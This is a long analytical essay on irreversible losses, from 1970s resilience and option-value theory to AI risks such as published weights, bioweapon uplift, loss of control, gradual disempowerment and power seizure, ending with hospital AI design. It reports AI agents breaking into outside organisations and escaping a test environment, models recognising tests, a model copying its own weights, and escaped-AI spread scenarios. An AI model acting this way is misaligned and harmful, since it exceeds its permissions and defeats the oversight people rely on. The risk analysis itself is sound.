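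This reply works best when the same people face the risk and get the benefit, and know about both. The maker of the diagnostic tool could ask each patient for consent and let those who refuse see a doctor who doesn't use the tool. The maker could also compensate the families of patients the tool harms.

The reply is weaker for bystanders, who can't refuse and may get nothing in return. Hugging Face and other companies may eventually benefit from knowing what AI agents can do, since it helps them prepare their defences. But OpenAI could have learned much of this in a properly isolated test. The loss from delay was therefore the time needed to isolate the test, which was probably far less than the loss from not testing at all.

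Bystanders also can't limit the damage if they don't know about it. Three days after identifying the July breaches, Anthropic notified its contractor and the organisations it could reach. OpenAI learned of the Australian incident in August and told the government in mid-September.

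## Why irreversible loss changes the decision

Learning from a failure depends on being able to carry on and work differently afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and the organisations their agents broke into could all do this after the breaches of 2026. Participants at the 1975 workshop where Holling proposed his boat drill discussed systems that occasionally cross a dangerous boundary so that their managers learn where it is. Clark and Swain noted that this assumes people can undo the crossing. They also listed the question of how irreversibility should affect the argument, but recorded no answer.

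### Too dangerous for trial and error

One of the workshop's conveners had already described technologies for which nobody could meet this condition. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, Häfele (1973) used "hypotheticality" to describe the situation of a technology too dangerous to develop by trial and error. He was thinking of nuclear power, which he supported.

Engineers can make a reactor accident as improbable as they like by adding safety devices, but they can't make it impossible. Even if they understand the physics of a control rod perfectly, they can't be sure what a particular rod will do, because nobody can completely measure its condition and surroundings. Häfele called the risk that remains the "residual risk". Engineers normally reduce a risk of this kind by building a machine, watching it fail and building a better one. Häfele wrote that "every country is too small"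 to do this with reactors, because the consequences of an accident would reach too far.

Reactor engineers therefore test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately, and have to make assumptions about how the parts will interact. A test of the whole plant would include the interactions, but Häfele argued that it would show only that one plant had worked at one time and place. He thought this partly explained why public debates about reactor safety never reached a conclusion.

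He applied the same reasoning to solar power. He estimated that a world drawing 100 million megawatts from sunlight would need collectors spread over about 20 times the area of West Germany. These might change the pattern of rainfall, and nobody could test that beforehand. This example is weaker than the reactor because people would build the collectors over decades and could stop if rainfall declined, at least if the change showed up promptly. A large project can still allow trial and error unless the harm arrives in one step or appears only after people can no longer stop it.

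### How corrections make retreat harder

People can also lose the ability to turn back when nothing physical prevents it. Walters, an ecologist and another of the workshop's conveners, called this "option foreclosure" in *Foreclosure of Options in Sequential Resource Development Decisions* (1975). He had noticed that natural resource projects often go wrong in the same way. Managers make a sensible investment but overlook something basic about how the system works. They fix the resulting trouble with another investment, which later needs its own fix, and each step makes the project more expensive to abandon.

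The US Army Corps of Engineers was spending about $1 million a year on dredging and cleaning the Tallahassee River estuary when it diverted another river into it to flush out the silt. But the extra fresh water formed a layer on top of the salt water, which stagnated and trapped the silt, and the yearly cost of dredging rose to $12 million.

The James Bay hydroelectric project in northern Quebec was a more advanced case of the same problem. Its promoters had promised 100,000 jobs, but it needed only about 12,000 workers. It would also do severe environmental damage and probably disrupt the lives of 1,200 indigenous people. According to Walters, the developers and the provincial government admitted that perhaps they should never have started, but said they had spent too much to stop. They had meant to export most of the electricity, but Canada was reconsidering those exports, so someone proposed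 a uranium enrichment industry to use it. Because Canada's own reactors did not run on enriched uranium, the developers then suggested changing the reactors.

The workshop notes include a sketch of the choice between retreat and correction, which a simplified calculation can reproduce. Let L be the loss from giving up now, C the cost of a correction and p the chance that the correction fails, after which the managers have to give up anyway. Correction looks better on average if

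C + pL < L

Suppose giving up on a project costs 10, while a correction costs 4 and has an even chance of failing. Trying the correction first costs 4 + 5 = 9 on average, so the managers go ahead. But while they try, other firms come to depend on the project, and giving up after a failed correction costs 16 instead of 10. The average is then 4 + 8 = 12, so the managers should have given up at the start. They wrongly assumed that giving up later would still cost 10. Walters wanted planners to ask, before each decision, what people are likely to decide next if it fails.

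Money already spent should not affect the choice, because it is gone either way, though Walters thought that people persist partly because they dislike admitting and paying for their mistakes. But stopping a project would also hurt the firms and workers who have come to rely on it, and that harm should count. A clinic that takes on more patients than its staff could plan for by hand relies on its software in the same way, even though it can switch the software off at any time.

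Walters chose his six examples of such sequences because they went badly. They show that option foreclosure happens, but not how often. He did not count the projects whose managers corrected a mistake once and had no further trouble.

### A small risk taken many times

A terminal loss is one after which there are no further attempts. If each deployment of a technology carries a chance p of terminal loss, and the deployments are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in n deployments is

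1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent, the total grows like this:

| Deployments | Chance of terminal loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 9.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 95 percent |

To keep the total over 1,000 deployments below 1 percent, each one must carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000.

An irreversible failure also prevents the benefits of later deployments. Suppose each deployment has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and each success brings a benefit of 1. If failures are recoverable, 1,000 deployments bring an average benefit of 999, with one failure to clean up. If the first failure ends everything, the average benefit is only about 632. The other 367 is lost because deployment stops, and this does not include the damage from the failure itself.

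If each deployment has an independent 0.1 percent chance of terminal loss, the total risk over 1,000 deployments is about 63 percent. If the 0.1 percent is instead the chance that the whole design has a fatal flaw, and any such flaw would show at the first use, then 1,000 deployments are no riskier than one. The risk per deployment may also fall as people gain experience. If it starts at 0.1 percent and halves after every 100 deployments, the total over 1,000 is about 18 percent. People can't learn the rate of terminal losses by counting them, since the first one ends the count, so they have to learn from smaller failures with the same causes.

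Clark and Swain report that Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at the workshop, complained that ecologists were reinventing the wheel, because Harvard Business School had for decades taught its graduates to diversify when in doubt. Diversifying works well when a single failure can't destroy everything. An investor who splits her money among ten firms survives the bankruptcy of one. But a society that tries ten technologies, each of which could ruin it, runs about ten times the risk of trying one.

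### What it is worth to be able to turn back

Raiffa was right that existing theory could handle much of the problem. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, had worked out how the prospect of learning more should affect a decision that people can't undo. They considered whether to develop land. Owners who preserve a valley can still build there if they later find that people care little about it, but owners who build first can't bring the valley back if they then find that people cared a great deal. Preserving the valley has an extra value, called option value or quasi-option value, because it keeps the choice open until the owners know more.

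Suppose a new system yields a benefit of 1 in its first period. In the second period, it either yields 4, with probability 0.8, or does harm valued at −10, with probability 0.2. The average for the second period is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. If the owners deploy the system permanently, it is worth 1 + 1.2 = 2.2.

Now suppose they will learn the truth about the system before the second period, whether or not they deploy it now. If they wait, they lose the first benefit but can avoid the harm, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If they deploy now and can withdraw the system before the second period, deploying is worth 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, less the average cost of withdrawal. They would need to withdraw only one time in five, so a withdrawal cost of 3 reduces the average by 0.6. If withdrawal costs more than 5, waiting is better. At a cost of 10, withdrawing the system is no better than leaving it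 in place.

| Choice | The truth comes out anyway | Only deployment reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy permanently | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Wait | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Deploy and withdraw if necessary | 4.2, less withdrawal | 4.2, less withdrawal |

If the owners can learn the truth only by deploying, they know no more after waiting than before. Deploying in the second period is then worth 1.2, less than even permanent deployment at the start. So waiting makes sense only if they have another way to learn. Jones and colleagues mention that biologists voluntarily stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. That pause was useful to the extent that the biologists could study the hazards without doing the experiments.

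A small trial can sometimes solve this. Suppose the owners deploy at a tenth of full size and can't withdraw, but do learn the truth. If the harm also shrinks to a tenth, the trial and what follows are worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.1, almost as much as waiting for information that arrives without a trial. If even a small trial can do the full harm, the value is only 1.3. Häfele described this problem for reactors.

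The example lists every outcome, whereas in Walters's cases the decisive fact was missing from the list. The −10 should also include everything that the loss prevents later, which people easily forget. Being able to withdraw the system helps only if the owners learn of the danger before it causes harm. Otherwise, deployment with that option is again worth 2.2.

### Objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that every act is irreversible in some respect. The delivery firm, for example, can never get back the morning when its robots stood still. If that is enough to make a loss irreversible, we can't use the word to distinguish the cases that need special caution from the rest.

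Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, offer an answer to Sunstein's objection. They grant that other things are irreversible too, and sort consequences by how hard they are to put right. The firm can refund its customers and leave most of them about as well off as before, but no refund can do this for a patient who has received a harmful dose. The withdrawal cost in the example also varies by degree, from 0, where people can turn back freely, to 10, where turning back is pointless. Sunstein's objection still has some force, because anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to say exactly what is lost and why nothing could replace it.

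Delay can also cause irreversible loss. A government that puts off removing a dam saves money and may learn more about the river, but the salmon that the dam blocks may die out in the meantime. In the example, the owners lose only the first period's benefit of 1 by waiting. If there is also a chance q that the opportunity disappears while they wait, waiting is worth 3.2 × (1 − q), and permanent deployment, worth 2.2, is better once q exceeds about 31 percent.

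Häfele and Walters disagreed about a version of this. In Häfele's model of population and energy use, society stood on the line between two very different futures. Häfele wanted society to move well into the region of stable growth, while Walters wanted it to stay on the line so that it could still choose a smaller population with plenty of energy. But a society on such a line can also drift off it in either direction without choosing to. Waiting therefore needs the same scrutiny as acting. Its one advantage is that people can often wait a year and then reconsider. This doesn't help the people harmed during that year, so their losses belong in the calculation.

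The remaining objection is that a rule against risking ruin could forbid every choice. If no benefit can make up for ruin, then any chance of it, however small, outweighs any benefit. People then couldn't adopt a technology that might cause ruin. They couldn't reject it either, since it might have saved them from some other disaster, so the rule wouldn't help them decide.

Häfele's answer was to compare a new risk with those of ordinary life, which he called "embedding". In the United States, the limit for the routine operation of nuclear plants was an extra radiation dose of 5 thousandths of a rem a year. People already received about 120 thousandths a year from natural sources, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains might add 50. The comparison helped people judge the size of the extra dose, but it did not prove that the dose was harmless. The evidence of harm came from doses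 about 10,000 times higher, and nobody could test whether the same relationship held at such low doses.

Comparing each project's risk with the natural risk can hide how small risks add up. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year from natural causes, and a project adds 1 in 10 million. That increases the risk by a thousandth, which seems negligible, but 1,000 such projects would double it. A limit on the total added risk is therefore more useful than a limit on each project.

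Testing can rarely support a probability of ruin as low as 1 in 10 million, so people should also ask how ruin would happen. If someone can describe the steps from a deployment to a terminal loss, and nobody can show which step would be prevented, there is reason for caution even without a number. The fact that nobody can rule out ruin is not enough reason by itself, because that is true of almost any act, including doing nothing.

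### A test for irreversibility

Walters saw little hope of predicting every mistake and suggested looking for measures of how easily people could retreat from one. The following questions are a simple version of such a measure. People should treat a possible failure as irreversible if they answer no to any of them.

- Could somebody reverse the damage at a cost they would really pay?
- Is there enough time to do it?
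- Would the capacity to correct the failure survive it?

An estimate of how hard a failure would be to reverse should assume the day people discover it, because others may depend on the system by then. Reversing a failure can also take more than avoiding it would have. *Some Remarks on Economic Growth, Resilience and Catastrophes* (Bürk and Häfele, 1976) models an economy that collapses once people consume slightly more than it can sustain. By the paper's rough figures, Western Europe in 1970 consumed about $1,460 a head and could have sustained at most $1,723. After a collapse, returning to $1,723 or even $1,460 would not have been enough for the economy to recover. People would have had to live for a while on less than the income that reached them from outside, such as foreign aid. The model is deliberately simple, and its numbers matter less than this difference between prevention and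 repair.

Time is sufficient if

time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse < time until the damage is permanent

Railway's 48-hour delay before it erases a deleted database makes the right-hand side two days.

The capacity to correct mistakes includes people, records, money and the authority to act. In Bürk and Häfele's model, an economy with no outside income cannot recover by cutting consumption, because consumption cannot fall below zero. Help has to come from something the collapse did not destroy. Likewise, a legal right to withdraw a system means little if nobody is left who can do its work.

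The questions give these answers for three failures at the delivery firm and the clinic:

| Failure | Cost of reversal | Time | Capacity to correct | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad map update strands every robot | Refunds and extra couriers | Most parcels can wait for hours | The old map and the staff remain | Reversible |
| A patient receives a harmful dose | No sum undoes it | None after treatment | The clinic survives, but the harm to the patient remains | Irreversible |
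| Physicians stop practising planning by hand | Retraining, which costs more each year | Until the software fails or the last skilled physician leaves | Only while someone can still teach | Reversible now, perhaps not later |

The clinic can answer yes to every question about the lost skill today and no in ten years, even if it never decides to give up the skill. It should therefore ask these questions again whenever it takes on more patients or a physician retires.

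## Which AI failures could be irreversible

The questions about cost, time and the capacity to correct also apply to failures that would affect far more people than a failure at a clinic or a delivery firm. Researchers discuss at least five: the release of dangerous model weights, AI help with biological weapons, AI systems that nobody can control, dependence on AI that people can't end, and the use of AI to seize power. The evidence for these failures is very uneven. Companies regularly publish model weights and can't take them back, but nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system.

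### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes publishing the weights as irreversible. Hosting websites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9 percent of them delete it when asked, ten copies remain, and any one of them is enough to distribute the model again.

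Nobody can withdraw access to a model's weights once they have been published. Whether harm follows depends on what the model can do, and users can retrain it to drop its safeguards or get better at a harmful task. Developers therefore have to judge before release what other people might turn the model into years later. OpenAI tried to do this for the open-weight models it published in August 2025 by retraining them as an attacker might, and reported that the retrained models did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The Report cites evidence that this prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose useful abilities.

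Few people dispute that model weights cannot be recalled once published. The debate is about how much each release adds to existing risk, which policy researchers call its "marginal risk". The Report warns that small increases can accumulate over many releases, just as the small risks of separate projects do.

Keeping a model closed delays public access to its abilities only for a limited time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may be permanently public within a year. Theft of the model's weights could make it public sooner. The Report states that no publicly confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025, but describes it as doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

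In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that openly releasing AI models gives defenders better tools and stops everyone from relying on a few companies' models. They acknowledge that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to promote it cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that later restricts open release can't recall the models already released.

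A developer that first offers a model through its own servers can still withdraw it. If nothing goes wrong, the developer can publish the weights later, which is the only irreversible step.

### Help with biological weapons

A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. If cases double every four days, authorities who respond 32 days late face 256 times as many. They may notice nothing before the outbreak begins, and then have only weeks to contain it. Measures such as contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiled medicines can help them recover. Although the deaths would be permanent, societies have survived pandemics, so their capacity to correct failures would probably survive most attacks too.

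In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release (2026). These results are only weak evidence that the models would provide such help. Many such tests measure what a model knows, and leading models now beat experts on some of them, but a novice also needs practical skill and must know what to ask the model.

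A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI helps novices with the practical work. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who could not. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent assessors judge the results. They describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

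The trial gives some reassurance about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a substantial benefit. At these rates, only four or five people in a group of 75 finish, so a comparison of two such groups could easily miss a near doubling of the rate. Stronger models have also come out since, and a trained biologist stuck on one step might benefit more than a novice who struggles with all of them. Completing a sequence of laboratory tasks is also not the same as making a weapon, which no researcher could ethically ask participants to attempt.

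Specialised biological software may matter more to experts than chatbots do. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the Report, says that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse and that 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools therefore has a high potential for misuse and cannot be withdrawn. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

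Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioweapons are a real danger but consider them no more an AI risk than an internet risk. In their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how. Governments can intervene at those steps, for example by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

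The trial fits their claim that practical work is a major obstacle. Their remedy depends on governments building the defences, and they concede that the American government's record on this is "underwhelming". The Report also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. If screening remains patchy, AI could make an attack more likely by removing other obstacles, even if it never helps anyone with the laboratory work.

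### AI systems beyond human control

The Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, every loss of control is irreversible or close to it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A system that escapes human control for only a weekend could meet the panel's definition but not the Report's. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened may only be using different definitions.

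Both bodies name much the same conditions for loss of control: an AI that tends to act against people's intentions, the ability to do so effectively, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the Report judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of a severe loss of control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the panel, whose 40 members work under a United Nations mandate, found that all three conditions had been present together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The breach was not irreversible, because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

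An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this ability by splitting it into component tasks. In the 2025 results that the Report reproduces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the others. The Report adds that models could not reliably pass the identity checks they would face when renting cloud computers. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights.

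A model is less likely to complete a series of tasks than any one of them. Suppose copying takes five steps. A model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes all five about 33 percent of the time, and one that succeeds at each 95 percent of the time completes them 77 percent of the time. But if one step is an identity check that the second model passes only one time in ten, its overall success rate falls to about 8 percent. One strong barrier can therefore stop most attempts, unless the model can keep retrying or get a person to do that step. The Institute's published results come from models that are now old.

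The time left to stop an escaped system depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day. Defenders then have to remove more than half of all copies every day to reduce the total. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 60 percent a day leaves about 110 after ten days, while removing 40 percent leaves about 6,200. Large models need expensive hardware, which limits where copies can run, but the most capable ones already run in several data centres, according to Vox.

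Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at what a government could do once a hostile AI had spread around the world. The study, for the American think tank RAND, considered options that one country might carry out quickly and alone:

- An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable the computers running the AI, along with those of hospitals and power grids.
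- Shutting down the global internet could cut the copies off from one another, but would also cut off the people trying to respond.
- A specialised "tool AI" could hunt the rogue one, if its operators could trust it and it was good enough to win.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable and predicted catastrophic side effects. A government may also need time to identify its attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the president's security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. These findings concern an AI that has already spread. While an AI still runs only on its developer's computers, staff can switch those computers off.

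Experts disagree widely about whether any of this will happen. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements all but ruled it out. Unlike tracking an asteroid, however, studying this risk could increase it, because researchers might have to build a dangerous AI to learn whether people could control it.

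### Dependence that removes the way back

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental advances alone could cause this. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages, for instance, has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came instead from a few companies run largely by AI, it would have less to fear from a general strike.

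People would lose bargaining power, and they would need that power to reverse the loss. The loss could happen over decades, with no obvious point at which it became irreversible. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it. Suppose a firm's costs are 100 with human staff and 60 with AI. If only one firm returned to human staff, it would lose its customers to its competitors, so all of them would have to return together. That would take a law, and by then the companies that profit from AI might have more influence over lawmakers than the workers do.

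*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a harsher version, in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would depend on how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs, since no single AI system causes the failure.

So far, the case for this scenario rests mostly on argument. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes the Report's finding that relying on AI can weaken memory and critical thinking. That finding makes a loss of independence more plausible, but it falls far short of showing that a society could become unable to govern itself. Researchers have had trouble measuring the loss of even one skill among a few dozen doctors.

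*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Building AI takes chip factories, power stations and stable government. If a weakened society could no longer maintain these, progress might stall and people might get time to recover. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is therefore most plausible if AI keeps the economy running well while people lose their say in it. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and the concentration of power but think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

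### Seizing power with AI

Rulers who seize power normally depend on soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order or change sides. If AI did enough of these people's work, a small group could rule without their cooperation. Citizens might then lose every means of replacing their government, including the courts, the press and mass refusal to work. The seizure might take only days, but preparing for it, by putting AI into the army and the police under a few people's command, would probably take years, during which others could still prevent it.

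Of the five failures, permanent authoritarian rule has the thinnest evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes it among the main sources of catastrophic risk, alongside uncontrolled AI, misuse by rogue actors and war between great powers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Report, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that politicians might use AI to tighten their hold on power and that this danger gets too little attention. These are expert warnings, not documented cases. Past dictatorships are imperfect grounds for either alarm or reassurance, because they all needed many people to cooperate.

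A measure that makes one irreversible failure less likely can make another more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also list authoritarianism among the risks of AI, but they object to restricting the most capable AI to a few closely watched organisations, a common remedy for the other dangers. This restriction would make it easier to keep AI from terrorists and to monitor it for signs of escape, but it would also give those organisations, and whichever government controls them, an advantage over everyone else. Making AI widely available has the opposite effects.

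### Speed, warning and the chance to correct

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the first failure to control an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Barnett and Scher.

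In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) recommend that society adapt to advanced AI alongside restricting what developers build and who gets access to it. They think such restrictions become harder to maintain as more developers catch up. To adapt, society would repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses and measure whether they work. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep doing this.

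These positions rest on different premises:

| Premise | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yudkowsky and Soares | Bernardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI change society? | Over decades | Perhaps too fast for anyone to react | Fast enough to make adaptation difficult |
| Will there be a usable warning? | Yes, from failures in less important uses | Not one that people can rely on | Often, if society looks for it |
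| Can people correct a failure afterwards? | Yes, with several layers of defence | No | Yes, if they have built the capacity |

History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change work slowly. Electric generators took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The Report says that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent in mid-2025. These figures count users, not hours, so they don't show that work itself has changed as quickly.

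*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that a slow start does not make AI like earlier technologies, because its effects may be gradual only at first. A change to an AI system can also reach the organisations already using it almost at once. ChatGPT's sycophantic update, for example, reached all its users by the next day. And attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2026. Slow adoption gives the most protection against dependence on AI, and much less against a pathogen or an escaped AI system.

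The evidence about warnings is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Such testing works if the system behaves the same way in both roles and can't gain access that nobody meant to give it. The Report says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment.

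That breach was a warning, and OpenAI had failed to act on earlier ones. The *Singapore Consensus* treats behaviour that undermines human control as both an early warning and a major obstacle to testing. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even good detection would be enough, because methods that work on a weak AI may fail on the first one strong enough to defeat them. The 2026 breaches can't settle this, because people could still stop all the models involved.

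The last premise, whether people can still correct a failure after it happens, matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares. Even a fast failure with little warning would allow a second attempt if enough people and institutions survived to make one. Vermeer's study supports their pessimism about an AI that has already spread, but not about one whose developer can still shut it down. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* considers whether society could make its infrastructure strong enough to stop an attack by a superintelligence. Such infrastructure would also protect society against people who directed a superintelligence to do harm, and would make open-weight models far less dangerous. The paper calls this hardening difficult, and nobody has shown that it is possible.

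Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument against relying on restrictions as a country's main defence. One breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared for it. But they accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues propose something similar, and the two sides differ mainly over how much restriction is worth its drawbacks.

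Restrictions may still not give society enough time to prepare. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability, and society needs 18 months to assess it, choose a defence and deploy it. If open-weight models gain the same ability after 3 to 12 months, the defence arrives 6 to 15 months late. If the ability enabled a new kind of online fraud, victims would lose money during that time, but banks and the police could improve their defences afterwards. If it enabled an attack with a contagious pathogen, the attack might happen before the defence was ready.

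## Choosing an approach for each function

A society that can recover from a new kind of fraud but not from a new pathogen needs different defences against each. The same is true inside a single organisation. One AI-dependent system usually does several jobs, and some of its failures do much more lasting damage than others. Its designers therefore have to choose between fail-safe and safe-to-fail design separately for each function, meaning each job whose failure they can describe. For each one they can ask four questions:

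- Can people undo the damage, given its cost, the time available and the capacity that would survive?
- Will the damage stay inside a boundary, such as one ward or 1 percent of users?
- Is there a safe state that the function can drop into?
- Will somebody notice the failure while there is still time to act?

Designers should answer each question twice, once for an outage and once for a wrong output, because the answers often differ. If every answer is yes, safe-to-fail design is reasonable, and designers then need to limit exposure and prepare to recover.

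When the answer is no, designers can often make it yes by changing the design. A cap on actions per hour creates a boundary, for instance, and a waiting period gives people time to notice a mistake. If the answer is still no, the designers have three options. They can rely on prevention if engineers can specify and test the function well enough given the harm it could cause. They can delay the AI's output until a person has checked it, or delay the whole function until they know more. Otherwise they should give the AI no authority, so that it only advises or has no part in the job.

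Withholding authority from an AI can also cause harm. Suppose hospital staff make a serious dosing mistake in 5 of every 10,000 orders, and an AI working alone would do so in only 1. Barring the AI then causes four avoidable mistakes per 10,000 orders. But staff make mistakes one at a time, while a faulty update could cause the AI to make as many mistakes in a day as it would normally make in years. The hospital should compare staff alone, the AI alone and the two together, and include the risk of a faulty update in the comparison.

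### A hospital with three uses of AI

Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule appointments, to decide which scans its radiologists read first, and to work out drug doses. In the first year, its answers might be:

| | Scheduling | Scan triage | Drug dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the damage? | Yes, by rebooking | Not if an urgent scan waits too long | Often not |
| Will it stay inside a boundary? | Yes, with a cap on changes | Yes, with a maximum wait | Only if updates reach one ward at a time |
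| Is there a safe state? | Clerks book by phone | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival | No, because withholding some drugs is dangerous |
| Will somebody notice in time? | Usually | Only with a maximum wait | Not reliably |
| Approach | Limited exposure and recovery | A strict time limit, then recovery | The AI proposes and has no authority |

Some scheduling errors do little harm. A double booking annoys two patients, and a clerk can fix it. But if the AI never makes a booking, the mistake is hard to notice, because the patient doesn't know when to expect an appointment. For a patient with suspected cancer, a month's delay may matter a great deal. The hospital should therefore treat urgent referrals as a separate function. A short conventional program can list every urgent referral that still has no date after two days.

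For triage, suppose an urgent scan would wait an hour without the AI. The AI recognises 95 percent of urgent scans, which then wait 10 minutes, and sends the other 5 percent to the back of the queue, where they wait three hours. The average wait for an urgent scan falls to 18.5 minutes, but the patients the AI misses wait three times as long as before, and bleeding in the brain can do permanent damage in that time. Adding a rule that no scan waits more than 90 minutes, however the AI ranks it, cuts the average to 14 minutes and halves the longest wait. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly because it depends only on how long a scan has waited.

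Dosing fails most of the questions. An overdose can kill, and a patient who needs insulin can't safely go without it while engineers look for a fault. So the AI proposes a dose, a pharmacist approves it, and a conventional program blocks anything above a fixed maximum. The hospital could later let the AI adjust certain doses by itself within a range a physician has set, provided every dose in that range is safe for the patient.

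### When the hospital comes to depend on the AI

These answers can become wrong even if the software never changes. Suppose after five years the hospital takes many more scans with the same number of radiologists, and the ordinary wait grows from one hour to eight. The AI still brings most urgent scans forward within 10 minutes, so the longer queue does little visible harm. But reading scans in order of arrival is no longer a safe state, because in an outage it would leave a bleeding patient waiting eight hours. The 90-minute rule also no longer works, because the radiologists can't read every scan that fast. The hospital now needs staff who can sort scans by urgency from the referral notes, or a limit on how many scans it accepts.

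With dosing, the change happens in the pharmacist's habits. If she approves 400 proposals a day and finds a mistake about once a month, she may start approving them without reading. The AI then decides the doses in practice, although the hospital's policy still gives it no authority. The hospital can check for this by planting wrong proposals that are blocked from reaching patients and counting how many she rejects. If she rejects 19 of 20 in the first year and 12 of 20 in the fourth, her review no longer protects patients as well as the hospital assumes.

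### Defence in depth

The hospital uses both approaches on the same drug. It tries to prevent a wrong dose and also prepares to treat a patient who receives one. Nuclear engineers call this kind of arrangement "defence in depth". A group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of it in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), and drug dosing can follow the same pattern:

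| Level | Nuclear plant | Drug dosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful design and construction prevent faults | The AI handles only the drugs and patients that engineers tested it on |
| 2 | Control systems correct deviations early | A monitor points out unusual proposals to the pharmacist |
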